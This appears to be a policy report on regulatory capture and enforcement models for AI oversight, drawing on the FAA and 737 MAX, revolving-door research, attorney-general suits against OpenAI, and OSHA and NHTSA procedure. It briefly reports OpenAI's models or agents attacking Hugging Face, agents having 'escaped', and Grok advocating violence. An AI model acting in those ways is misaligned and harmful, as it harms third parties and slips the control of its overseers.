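Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) mission in 1996, so the agency no longer had MMS's conflict of duties, but it still depended on manufacturers' engineers. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, a practice it adopted because it could not hire enough specialists to check everything itself. In 2011 *Changing Business as Usual* praised this kind of arrangement as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts".

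The FAA once appointed individual engineers, who answered to its own staff, but from 2009 it let Boeing select and manage them as a unit within the company.

Under this system the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and the FAA's specialists did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

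Boeing had also misled the FAA about MCAS, as it admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, so the failure was partly due to deception, which can also happen to an independent regulator. Delegation is not always dangerous either, since US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from 2009 to 2025, while the FAA relied heavily on it. The 737 MAX is a reason not to let a company's employees approve a new, safety-critical feature that the regulator's staff do not understand. Congress tightened the system in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in whom manufacturers appoint to do this work.

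### Measuring capture

Disasters are a biased sample, because people rarely investigate friendly relationships between inspectors and companies when nothing goes wrong. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) instead studied the attitudes of nursing-home inspectors in Australia. It found that an inspector could show any one of three forms of capture without the others: identifying with the industry, sympathising with companies' difficulties in meeting standards, and lacking toughness.

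Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted capture, as measured by identification and sympathy, but having worked there in the past did not. These are correlations in one industry, and people who already liked nursing-home companies may have been keener to work for them. Still, the finding suggests that restricting inspectors' later jobs matters at least as much as restricting who can become an inspector based on past jobs.

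Later research is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because a strong record impresses employers. The difference makes sense if law firms pay for litigation skill and patent applicants value a helpful examiner. An AI developer might hire an inspector for either reason.

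### The same routes in AI

Most people who can judge a test of a frontier model work for a developer, have worked for one, or could get a job at one. Developers pay far more than the civil service, and much of that pay is in shares. An evaluator who kept shares after leaving a developer could profit from approving its next model, a conflict that few of the inspectors in Louisiana would have had. An inspectorate would have to make recruits sell their shares, which some could not easily do if the company was still private.

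People often move between laboratories, policy groups and government. Of the 18 people whom Ziosi lists as contributors to *Trust but Verify*, six had changed affiliation by the time it appeared in November 2026. Three moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, two to Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Nothing suggests that any of them shaped their advice to please a future employer, but a state that wants expert advice on its AI law must ask people whom developers may soon want to hire.

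Staff who move between AI developers and government also bring expertise to public agencies. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. A rule barring developers' former staff from government would have prevented the institute from hiring one of the field's best-known researchers.

Official evaluators also work inside departments with other goals. The UK AI Security Institute's parent ministry tries to attract AI investment, and the US Commerce Department, which houses the institute's American counterpart, promotes American business. Neither institute collects royalties or issues orders, so the conflict is milder than at MMS. It would become serious if either department gained the power to stop a training run. HSE's position is a better model because it sits under the Department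 for Work and Pensions, which does not promote the industries HSE inspects.

Reliance on the industry's own standards may be the hardest form of capture to prevent. SB 53 already relies on industry more than Interior did, because each developer writes its own frontier AI framework. An inspectorate could require more, but its first draft standards would probably draw on developers' published practices for lack of anything better. The lesson from API is that regulators should use the industry's expertise and have someone with no stake in the standards check them.

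An attorney general has fewer of these ties because the office usually faces a developer as an opponent in a single case, although campaign donors can create others. Its lawyers may also hope to join the firms that defend developers, which could make them tougher if deHaan's result applies to them.

### Remedies

Funding is the easiest of these problems to fix. The National Commission proposed paying for offshore regulation with industry fees. At the time, fees covered only about 3% of the regulator's budget. If an AI inspectorate employed 100 people at $500,000 each a year, including overheads, and ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. A legislature should set the levy by formula, because an agency that had to negotiate its budget with the ten companies would depend on them for its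 funding. It should also avoid basing fees on the violations inspectors find. Since 2012, HSE has charged companies for the time it spends on serious breaches, and critics complain that it profits from finding them.

Rotating inspectors between sites limits their personal loyalty to the companies they inspect. The board noted that the US nuclear and mine safety regulators do this for that reason. But there are only a handful of large AI developers, so an inspector would soon return to the first, and each move would sacrifice months spent learning a company's systems. Sending inspectors in pairs, which most of the Gulf inspectors interviewed favoured, would preserve more of that knowledge. In 2009, inspectors worked alone on 41% of inspections.

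A cooling-off period bars former inspectors from joining a company they regulated. It addresses the ambition to work for such a company, which Makkai and Braithwaite found most telling. MMS planned a two-year wait after the Lake Charles investigation. In AI, a researcher's skills would go stale after two years out of the laboratories, and many good candidates would refuse the job. A shorter, paid wait would help. It would also be reasonable to take inspectors off a company's file as soon as they discuss a job there. Federal law already forbade that kind of conflict in 2008, but nobody stopped the Louisiana inspector's four visits at the time.

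Ordinary anti-corruption rules are also limited because the revolving door between regulators and industry can work without any agreement, as DeChiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. Inspectors see whom the industry has hired before and infer what it rewards, so there is no deal for an investigator to uncover. DeChiara and Schwarz also warn that banning such moves altogether has drawbacks.

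Publishing decisions makes this quiet kind of favouritism easier to detect, because outsiders can look for patterns in the decisions rather than evidence of a deal. An inspectorate would need to publish the notices it withdrew and its reasons for taking no action, as well as the notices it served. At MMS, a district manager could cancel an inspector's violation notice, and an inspector who disagreed had no effective way to appeal. Some details of AI safeguards would have to stay secret because attackers could use them, but a summary would usually be enough to show that the inspectorate had treated two developers differently.

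A second enforcer is useful when the first refuses to act. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI even though the state's emergency office had decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable under SB 53. The office's reading of the statute shows no sign of capture. The federal government and five Gulf states obtained a settlement of more than $20 billion from BP over Deepwater Horizon, but only after the harm was done.

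To act as a check on a captured inspectorate, the attorney general would need independent access to evidence, since an agency that had overlooked a danger would have little about it in its files. The statute should also say that an inspector's approval is not a complete defence in court. Developers would object that they could follow an inspector's instructions and still face a lawsuit. A fair compromise would protect a company that had told the inspectorate everything relevant, but allow suits against one that had concealed a known danger.

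## Elected attorneys general and political motives

An attorney general can sue when an inspectorate has grown too close to the industry. But most attorneys general must win elections, so a case can help or hurt them for reasons unrelated to whether the company broke the law.

### What an attorney general can gain

A suit against a famous company brings publicity on the day it is filed, while the ruling may come after the attorney general has left office. A politician can therefore benefit from a case that the state eventually loses. Many attorneys general also hope for higher office. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became governors, and Kamala Harris of California became a senator and then vice president.

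Party fundraising adds to these incentives. The Republican Attorneys General Association, founded in 1999, and its Democratic counterpart, founded in 2002, collect donations from companies, law firms and interest groups and spend them on campaigns for the office. The two associations had an informal agreement not to campaign against each other's incumbents, which the Republican association ended in 2017.

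Donors can also meet attorneys general at the associations' events. In 2014 Eric Lipton of The New York Times reported that Missouri's attorney general, a Democrat, had pulled out of a multistate investigation of an energy drink after the maker's lobbyist approached him at one of them. Political influence can stop cases as well as start them, and the public seldom hears about cases that attorneys general do not bring.

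Private law firms that work for the state on a contingency fee have their own financial interest in a case. They receive a share of the money recovered, and nothing if the state loses. This lets a small attorney general's office sue a very rich company, but it also gives the firm reason to prefer a large payment to an order that makes the company safer, such as one requiring a monitoring system, because the order would not add to the firm's fee.

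Florida limits these fees by statute. The firm can receive at most 25% of the first $10 million, and its share falls in steps to 5% of anything above $25 million. In millions of dollars, the most it could earn from a recovery of $100 million is

2.5 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 3.75 = 8.5

California's supreme court allowed contingency fees in the lead paint litigation in 2010, provided that government lawyers kept control of the case.

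### Research on partisanship

Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, has compiled a database of lawsuits that states filed jointly. He counts about 80 against the federal government during Barack Obama's eight years as president, about 160 during Donald Trump's first four, and more than 130 during Joe Biden's four. The annual rate rose from about 10 to 40, then fell slightly. Democrats brought nearly all of the suits against Trump's administration, and Republicans brought nearly all of those against Biden's.

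Margaret Lemos and Kevin Quinn used a more careful test in *Litigating State Interests* (2015). They examined briefs that attorneys general filed in other people's cases at the US Supreme Court between 1979 and 2013, and compared the party makeup of each group of signers with that of a random selection of attorneys general then in office. For the first 20 years, the signers were generally indistinguishable from the random selection. After 2000, the groups of signers became decidedly more partisan, particularly among Republicans. States filed opposing briefs in only 6% of cases, but in those cases they divided more clearly by party.

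Neither study shows that an attorney general acted in bad faith, since Democrats and Republicans can honestly disagree about what the law means. The figures concern disputes over federal policy and constitutional law, whereas Nolette has found that attorneys general still often cooperate across party lines against companies. For example, offices of both parties led the 40-state investigation of Google. In August 2025, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to 12 AI companies about children's safety, according to PPC Land (2026). Party loyalty is therefore a poor general explanation for suits against AI developers, though it may explain some of them.

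### Texas and Media Matters

The best-documented recent dispute over an attorney general's motives concerns Texas's investigation of Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press. On 16 November 2023 the group reported that the social network X had placed companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". X sued Media Matters on 20 November, and Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, a Republican, opened his investigation the same day.

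Paxton said he was acting to protect consumers. Texas law forbids a business from disparaging another's services with false statements, and X claimed that Media Matters had manipulated data to produce its examples. Paxton's office demanded records of the group's funding, its spending in Texas, its communications with X's advertisers and its reporting process. Media Matters, which had no significant ties to Texas, sued Paxton in Washington, D.C., alleging that he was punishing it for its journalism.

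A federal judge blocked the demand in April 2024, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the order in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025). Media Matters had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that Paxton's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the response. The trial judge found ample evidence of motive. Paxton had announced the investigation as a reaction to the article, called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization", and urged other attorneys general to investigate it.

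The group also proved that the demand had affected its work. Its editors had declined to publish two articles by the reporter concerned, and staff had avoided discussing related subjects in writing or in meetings. Twitter had earlier sued Paxton over a similar demand, made after it banned Trump. It lost in 2022 because its evidence that the demand had discouraged its speech was too vague.

The Media Matters ruling is strong, but it is a finding of probable retaliation made before any trial. Paxton also made the judges' decision easier by not disputing in the trial court that the investigation was retaliatory. His office argued instead that the reporting was not protected speech and that the court could not hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters Shielded From Records Bid Over Musk's X Report*. The D.C. Circuit found no evidence that Media Matters had set out to mislead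 consumers. A retaliation claim would be harder to win against an attorney general who said less in public and contested the motive.

### Missouri and the chatbots' opinion of Trump

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, also a Republican, wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft after someone asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey said in *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's Gemini had put Trump last. He did not accuse Microsoft's chatbot of doing so.

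Bailey justified his inquiry by saying that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral while possibly training them to distort facts, which would deceive consumers. He cited Trump's support for Israel as proof that the ranking was wrong. He asked whether the companies treated political viewpoints differently and demanded all internal records on how they selected or censored inputs. He also warned that they might lose a federal protection for websites that host other people's content.

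This theory could work if a company promised a neutral chatbot and secretly instructed it to favour one party, because a consumer protection lawyer could prove deception by comparing the promise with the instructions. But Bailey had no such instructions, only chatbot rankings of presidents that he disliked, and a court cannot easily call a ranking false when it is a matter of opinion. The records he asked for would also have covered much of how the companies train their models.

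Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud claim "performatively ridiculous" in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said the power to enforce consumer law does not allow an attorney general to pressure companies into changing what their products say about Trump. The libertarian magazine Reason accused Bailey of harassing the companies, so the criticism did not come only from the left.

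Platformer also pointed out that Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had just called itself "MechaHitler" and advocated violence, had not received a letter. An attorney general mainly worried about antisemitism in chatbots would have had an obvious reason to write to xAI.

Bailey left office in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI under Trump. His move shows that an attorney general's next job may depend on a president as well as on voters, though it isn't evidence of a bargain.

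### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is another Republican. The governor appointed him to fill a vacancy in 2025. On 9 April 2026 he announced an investigation into whether ChatGPT had helped the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University, and he later expanded it to cover possible crimes, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). On 1 June he filed a civil suit in Highlands County, a rural area of about 100,000 people, against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

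The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rest on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices:

- unfair practices, such as selling a dangerous product without adequate safety testing;
- unconscionable practices, meaning ones that exploit users who have no real choice about the terms;
- deceptive statements about ChatGPT's safety and reliability;
- collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

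The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant in all of them except fraudulent misrepresentation.

Uthmeier's stated reason for suing is that OpenAI ignored warnings from inside and outside the company and exposed children to great risk. Florida links ChatGPT to suicides, shootings and compulsive use by teenagers. PPC Land reports that the state also alleges OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to about a week to launch a day before a Google announcement. Florida thus wants a court to apply a duty of reasonable care to a developer without any AI safety statute. Its two negligence counts use the standard that SB 1047 would have imposed in California, although the alleged harms come mostly from conversations rather than catastrophic misuse.

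The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, its legal fees, and damages, including punitive damages. It also wants permanent orders against the practices, the data collection and the misleading statements. Lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman signed the complaint, which gives no terms for their pay.

OpenAI responded by moving the case to federal court. In July, Florida called the company's arguments for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The state had disclaimed any federal claim, although its count on children's data relies on standards in a federal privacy law. A federal judge sent the case back to state court, Dickerson reported on 14 September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). The dispute mattered partly because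 Florida has demanded a jury, which in state court would come from local residents. It also took more than three months, during which no court decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT. He also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language. His evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Because Altman had publicly called for a slowdown, the state argued that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The motion is the latest reported step in the case.

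### One test for both parties

Motives are hard to prove, and a case that helps a politician may still be right. A more useful test is whether the case would look sound if the attorney general belonged to the other party. A sound case concerns what a company did or promised, not opinions the attorney general dislikes. In such a case, the office has some evidence before it accuses anyone, and its demands fit the alleged breach. It can also explain why it chose this company over similar ones, including the attorney general's political allies.

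Democratic attorneys general can fail the same test. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that opposes abortion, to find out whether it had misled donors and clients about its services. That is a proper subject for consumer law, but the subpoena also sought donors' identities, and people who give to a controversial cause have good reason to fear exposure.

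| Inquiry | Party | Best reason to think it sound | Best reason to suspect politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Media Matters | Republican | X had alleged in court that the group manipulated data | Paxton attacked the group's politics when he opened the inquiry |
| New Jersey, First Choice | Democratic | Consumer law covers misleading claims about services | The state demanded donors' identities |
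| Missouri, four AI companies | Republican | A false promise of neutrality could deceive users | The inquiry began with answers about one politician, and xAI received no letter |
| Florida, OpenAI | Republican | The state describes specific deaths and safety shortcuts | The September request goes well beyond the June complaint |
| California, OpenAI | Democratic | OpenAI had disclosed that its models attacked Hugging Face | The state sued one developer although others had also had incidents |

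Florida's June complaint and California's suit both do fairly well. Each concerns a product or a test and relies partly on OpenAI's own statements. Attorneys general from both political parties have also investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, including Republicans in Iowa and Alabama and a Democrat in Delaware.

Uthmeier's motion for an injunction is the weakest part of the two cases. His ten counts are about people who used ChatGPT, and in June he did not ask the court to restrict the development of new models. Most of the agent incidents came to light afterwards, so he had a reason to ask for more. But escaped agents are a different danger from a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and a Highlands County judge would have to decide which guardrails OpenAI needs for models it builds in another state. California's request for changes in how OpenAI tests its models is closer to the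 harm California alleges.

Other supposed signs of political motive do not distinguish Uthmeier from Bonta. Uthmeier sued 53 days after announcing his investigation, and Bonta about 73 days after announcing his. Uthmeier filed his motion 36 days before the 3 November elections for attorney general in their states, and Bonta served his subpoena 34 days before them, though he did not sue until 13 days afterwards. Suing Altman personally is unusual but not political in itself, since British courts also punish directors for safety offences.

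Both attorneys general have also spoken as if they had already won. Bonta accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. Uthmeier said "We're going to make them pay for hurting our kids" at a news conference, according to The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids*. He has also said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Elizabeth Mall, a private plaintiff, opens her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI with that remark. An attorney general's accusation can influence other cases before any court has tested it, and a prosecutor considering criminal charges has particular reason to be careful.

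### Motions, retaliation claims and First Choice

A company that suspects an investigation is political can first use the ordinary procedure for contesting a subpoena. In Texas it can ask a state court to narrow or cancel the demand, or refuse and wait for a court order, as in California. But a recipient that hides or destroys documents to avoid complying commits a crime. These procedures work best against demands that are too broad, and a judge may shorten the list of documents without considering why the attorney general wanted them.

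In a retaliation claim, the court considers the attorney general's motive. Media Matters obtained its order about five months after Paxton opened his investigation, although the appeal took another year. It could sue in Washington, where it is based, because Paxton had sent someone there to deliver the demand. Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, describes federal courts as increasingly willing to hear such suits against attorneys general from other states.

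In April 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that First Choice could sue in federal court before any state court had enforced New Jersey's subpoena, which made such claims easier to begin. The court decided only that First Choice had suffered the kind of injury that allows it to sue, and the case now returns to a trial court. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) overstates the ruling when it reports that the justices found a likely violation of the First Amendment, which protects speech and association. Americans United for Life's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a great victory but describes the question as narrow and procedural.

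King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling "a new and potentially powerful tool" for other recipients of such demands, especially if a demand burdens speech or association. An AI developer might use it if an attorney general demanded its private discussions with policy groups soon after it had criticised him. Missouri's letters would be a harder case because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were.

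These protections help only companies willing to go to court. Douek told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of letters like Bailey's, since embarrassing emails can be useful without a lawsuit. Many companies find it cheaper to please an official than to sue one, and if a company quietly changes its chatbot, no judge will review the threat. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment on Bailey's letters or did not reply.

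Judges are a stronger check once a case is in court, because the state has to prove its claims. But they may have political incentives too. Trial judges in Florida and California stand for election, though without party labels, whereas federal judges serve for life.

Voters provide the weakest protection for an unpopular target. They can remove an attorney general who wastes public money or ignores real dangers. But Media Matters has no votes in Texas, and most large AI developers are based in California. An attorney general elsewhere can harass them with little electoral risk, and may even benefit from it.

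### Appointed enforcers and political pressure

The best argument for electing attorneys general is that they can act against a governor's wishes. Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco industry in 1994 to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers. The governor, Kirk Fordice, went to court to stop him and failed. Fordice could have dismissed an appointed attorney general. Mississippi settled in 1997, and a year later 46 other states and the tobacco companies agreed on payments of about $206 billion over 25 years, along with limits on advertising. Moore also relied on private lawyers working for contingency fees, because his office could not have matched the industry's spending.

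Appointing enforcers does not keep politics out either. New Jersey is one of the few states where the governor appoints the attorney general, so an appointed official issued the First Choice subpoena. The president appoints the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members. Two months later the agency sent Media Matters a demand, so the group faced much the same treatment from an appointed agency as it had from an elected official. An order of the D.C. Circuit (2025) lists some of the material the agency demanded, including all of the group's studies of social media advertising, the data and code behind them, and its regular financial statements. The group again alleged retaliation, and a federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025.

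A similar dispute arose under a Democratic administration in New York. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, the head of the state's Department of Financial Services, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun advocacy. The US Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that, if the association's allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. New York is now putting its AI oversight office in the same department. The office will have technical staff that most attorneys general lack, but its officials will also be able to make threats that companies find hard to ignore.

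HSE has faced a different kind of political pressure. In 2011 British ministers announced that it would cut proactive inspections by a third, as part of a campaign to reduce burdens on business. This was a public policy that applied to whole industries, and ministers could defend it in Parliament. However, the 1974 Act forbids them to direct HSE on enforcement in a particular case. A statute for an AI inspectorate could copy that rule and give the agency's head a fixed term. The government could still weaken enforcement against every developer by cutting the agency's budget, but it would find it harder to punish one developer for its opinions or spare another because of its political connections.

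## OSHA citations and NHTSA recalls

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, enforces workplace safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, enforces vehicle safety, which now includes the software that drives cars. Both employ technical investigators, much as HSE does, but a company that disagrees with them can usually get a decision from someone outside the agency before it has to change anything.

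### From inspection to final order

An OSHA inspector may visit a workplace after a complaint or an accident, or as part of a scheduled programme. The inspector reports to an area director, who decides whether to send the employer a citation. The citation names the rule, describes the violation, sets a deadline for fixing it and proposes a penalty. OSHA must issue the citation within six months of the violation.

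The employer then has 15 working days to contest the citation. If it does not, the citation becomes final and no court can review it. If it does, the case moves to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a separate agency with its own judges and three commissioners whom the president appoints. The Labor Department's lawyers must prove the violation to one of these judges. Any commissioner can call up the judge's decision for review within 30 days, according to Mondaq. Otherwise the decision becomes final, and the losing side has 60 days to take the case to a federal appeals court.

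An employer that contests a citation in good faith does not have to fix the hazard until the case ends. A British improvement notice is also suspended during an appeal, but OSHA has no equivalent of Britain's prohibition notice. If an inspector finds an imminent danger and the employer refuses to remove it, the inspector can warn the workers, but only a federal judge can order the employer to stop. An order issued without hearing the employer lasts five days at most.

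American law allows faster orders in some cases. California runs its own workplace inspectorate with federal approval, and its inspectors can ban the use of a machine that creates an imminent hazard. The employer can demand a hearing within 24 hours.

J. J. Keller's *OSHA penalty amounts won’t increase in 2026* (2026) gives OSHA's maximum penalties as $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer that misses the deadline for fixing a hazard can owe another $16,550 a day. These amounts usually rise each year with inflation, but they stayed the same in 2026 because a lapse in government funding stopped officials from publishing the price index needed to calculate the increase. The maximum for a wilful or repeated violation is about a sixth of SB 53's $1 million maximum.

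### The general duty clause

Most citations rest on a specific OSHA standard. Where none applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Fairfax (2003), in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*, lists four things that the agency must prove:

- the employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its own employees were exposed;
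- the hazard was a recognised one;
- it was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- there was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

The fourth element of the General Duty Clause test requires OSHA to identify the missing precaution and show that it would have worked, which reverses the British burden of proof. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* gives the four-part test as one reason the clause accounts for so few of the agency's citations.

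OSHA can still win a case about an unusual hazard. In February 2010 a killer whale killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld in Florida. No standard covered work with killer whales, so in August OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause, just inside the six-month limit. SeaWorld argued that its training programme made the work safe enough. A commission judge upheld the citation in 2012 with a penalty of $7,000, and a federal appeals court agreed in April 2014 by two to one. SeaWorld's own safety rules and incident reports helped prove that it had recognised the danger, and the fact that it had started keeping trainers further from the whales helped prove that doing so was feasible.

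According to Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*, OSHA cannot use the clause against an employer that creates a hazard for other people if none of its own employees are exposed. This gap, which Section 3 of the British Act covers, would matter a great deal for AI. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* also requires inspectors to document an employee's exposure within the six months before the citation.

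### A commission that could not decide cases

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) needs two commissioners to decide a case. By March 2025 it had been without a quorum for nearly two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025), and its only remaining member was about to leave. It then had no members until Jonathan L. Snare was sworn in on 25 November 2025 (OSHRC, *Chairman Jonathan L. Snare*). A single commissioner can choose cases for review but cannot decide them. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for May 2026* (2026) shows 36 cases waiting at the start of that month and the same 36 at the end.

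How the lack of a quorum affects an employer depends on whether its case is already under review. If no commissioner orders a review of a judge's decision, the decision becomes final as usual and the employer can go to court. But a case already under review has to wait. Investigate Midwest's *federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) found that some cases had been waiting since 2017, and that the employers involved did not have to make safety changes or pay their fines in the meantime. The empty seats can therefore help an employer that has already lost before a judge.

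The earlier stage has also slowed. Investigate Midwest calculated that the commission's judges took less than 18 months per case in 2015 and now take more than two years, although their caseload has fallen by more than half.

A legislature that wants independent review of an AI inspectorate could avoid the worst of this by letting commissioners serve until somebody replaces them, or by sending cases to an ordinary court if the commission misses a deadline.

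### How NHTSA investigates a defect

American carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency looks for defects afterwards, starting with complaints from drivers. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), the agency received 75,267 complaints in 2019, and 32,482 of them needed a closer look. Manufacturers must also report deaths, injuries and other warning signs.

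Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and driverless systems. NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, according to Mondaq's *driving into 2026*. How useful the reports are depends on companies filing them promptly, and CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems* describes an investigation into whether Tesla repeatedly filed them late.

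When NHTSA sees a suspicious pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, and its engineers ask the manufacturer for information such as complaints, crash records, design changes and its own view of the problem. If the engineers think a recall may be necessary, they usually move to an engineering analysis, which is more thorough and can include tests at the agency's vehicle research centre in Ohio. Sidley's *Open for Business* (2025) counted 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses opened between mid-March and the end of November 2025. In one case, NHTSA opened an investigation of a driverless-car operator because of a media report alone, with no crash or complaint.

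If NHTSA's engineers find a defect, the agency can write to the manufacturer and request a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA issues an initial decision, and the manufacturer can then argue its case at a public meeting. NHTSA can then issue a final decision and order a recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, or NHTSA can ask the court to enforce it. The judge considers the evidence afresh, and the government has to prove that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

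### Why companies recall "voluntarily"

Manufacturers decide on nearly all recalls before NHTSA issues an order, so the industry calls them voluntary. But a manufacturer that knows of a safety defect must by law report it to NHTSA within five working days, tell owners and fix the vehicles free of charge. Breaking these rules can cost it up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

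NHTSA has often made its opinion clear before a manufacturer announces a recall. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, and the Inspector General explained that discussions with the agency often led manufacturers to act before it opened one. By recalling early, a company avoids a public finding that its product is defective and keeps more control over the description of the problem and the repair.

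NHTSA has reasons to prefer this route too. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars whose rear brakes allegedly locked too soon. It lost at trial in 1987 and on appeal in 1988. In 2023 the airbag company ARC rejected NHTSA's request to recall 67 million inflators that could burst. NHTSA issued an initial decision that September and held a public meeting in October, but it had not issued a final order by the end of 2024.

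A negotiated recall is faster, but the agency may have to accept a repair it would not have chosen.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas using the system had hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis in June 2022.

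NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes. In more than half, there was too little data, Autopilot was off, another party was at fault or the crash was not relevant, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. Among the rest, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's warnings and controls were too weak for a system that needs constant supervision, and so did not hold drivers solely responsible for their mistakes.

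Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA. The company said it did not agree with the agency's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation. As the remedy, Tesla sent a software update over the internet that added more prominent alerts and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

On 25 April 2024, 135 days after the filing, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. It also records Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In five of the 20 crashes, NHTSA's preliminary analysis suggested that drivers had accidentally turned off the automated steering by moving the wheel, while the car kept controlling its speed. When testers covered the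 cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software.

The test result is stronger evidence against the remedy than the crash count. Twenty crashes among two million cars could be an improvement, but nobody can tell without knowing how far the cars travelled on Autopilot before and after the update. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Fortune (2024) that no monitoring technology can force a driver to pay attention. If she is right, better warnings could not have been a complete remedy.

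The public has learned little since then. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its whole first response confidential, as NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records, so the agency published none of it. By early December 2026, more than 31 months after opening the query, NHTSA had apparently still not announced an outcome. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 vehicles had received the update by January, a completion rate of

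2,007,492 ÷ 2,031,220 = 98.8%

That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures how many cars have the new software, not whether the software prevents crashes.

### Waymo and the school buses

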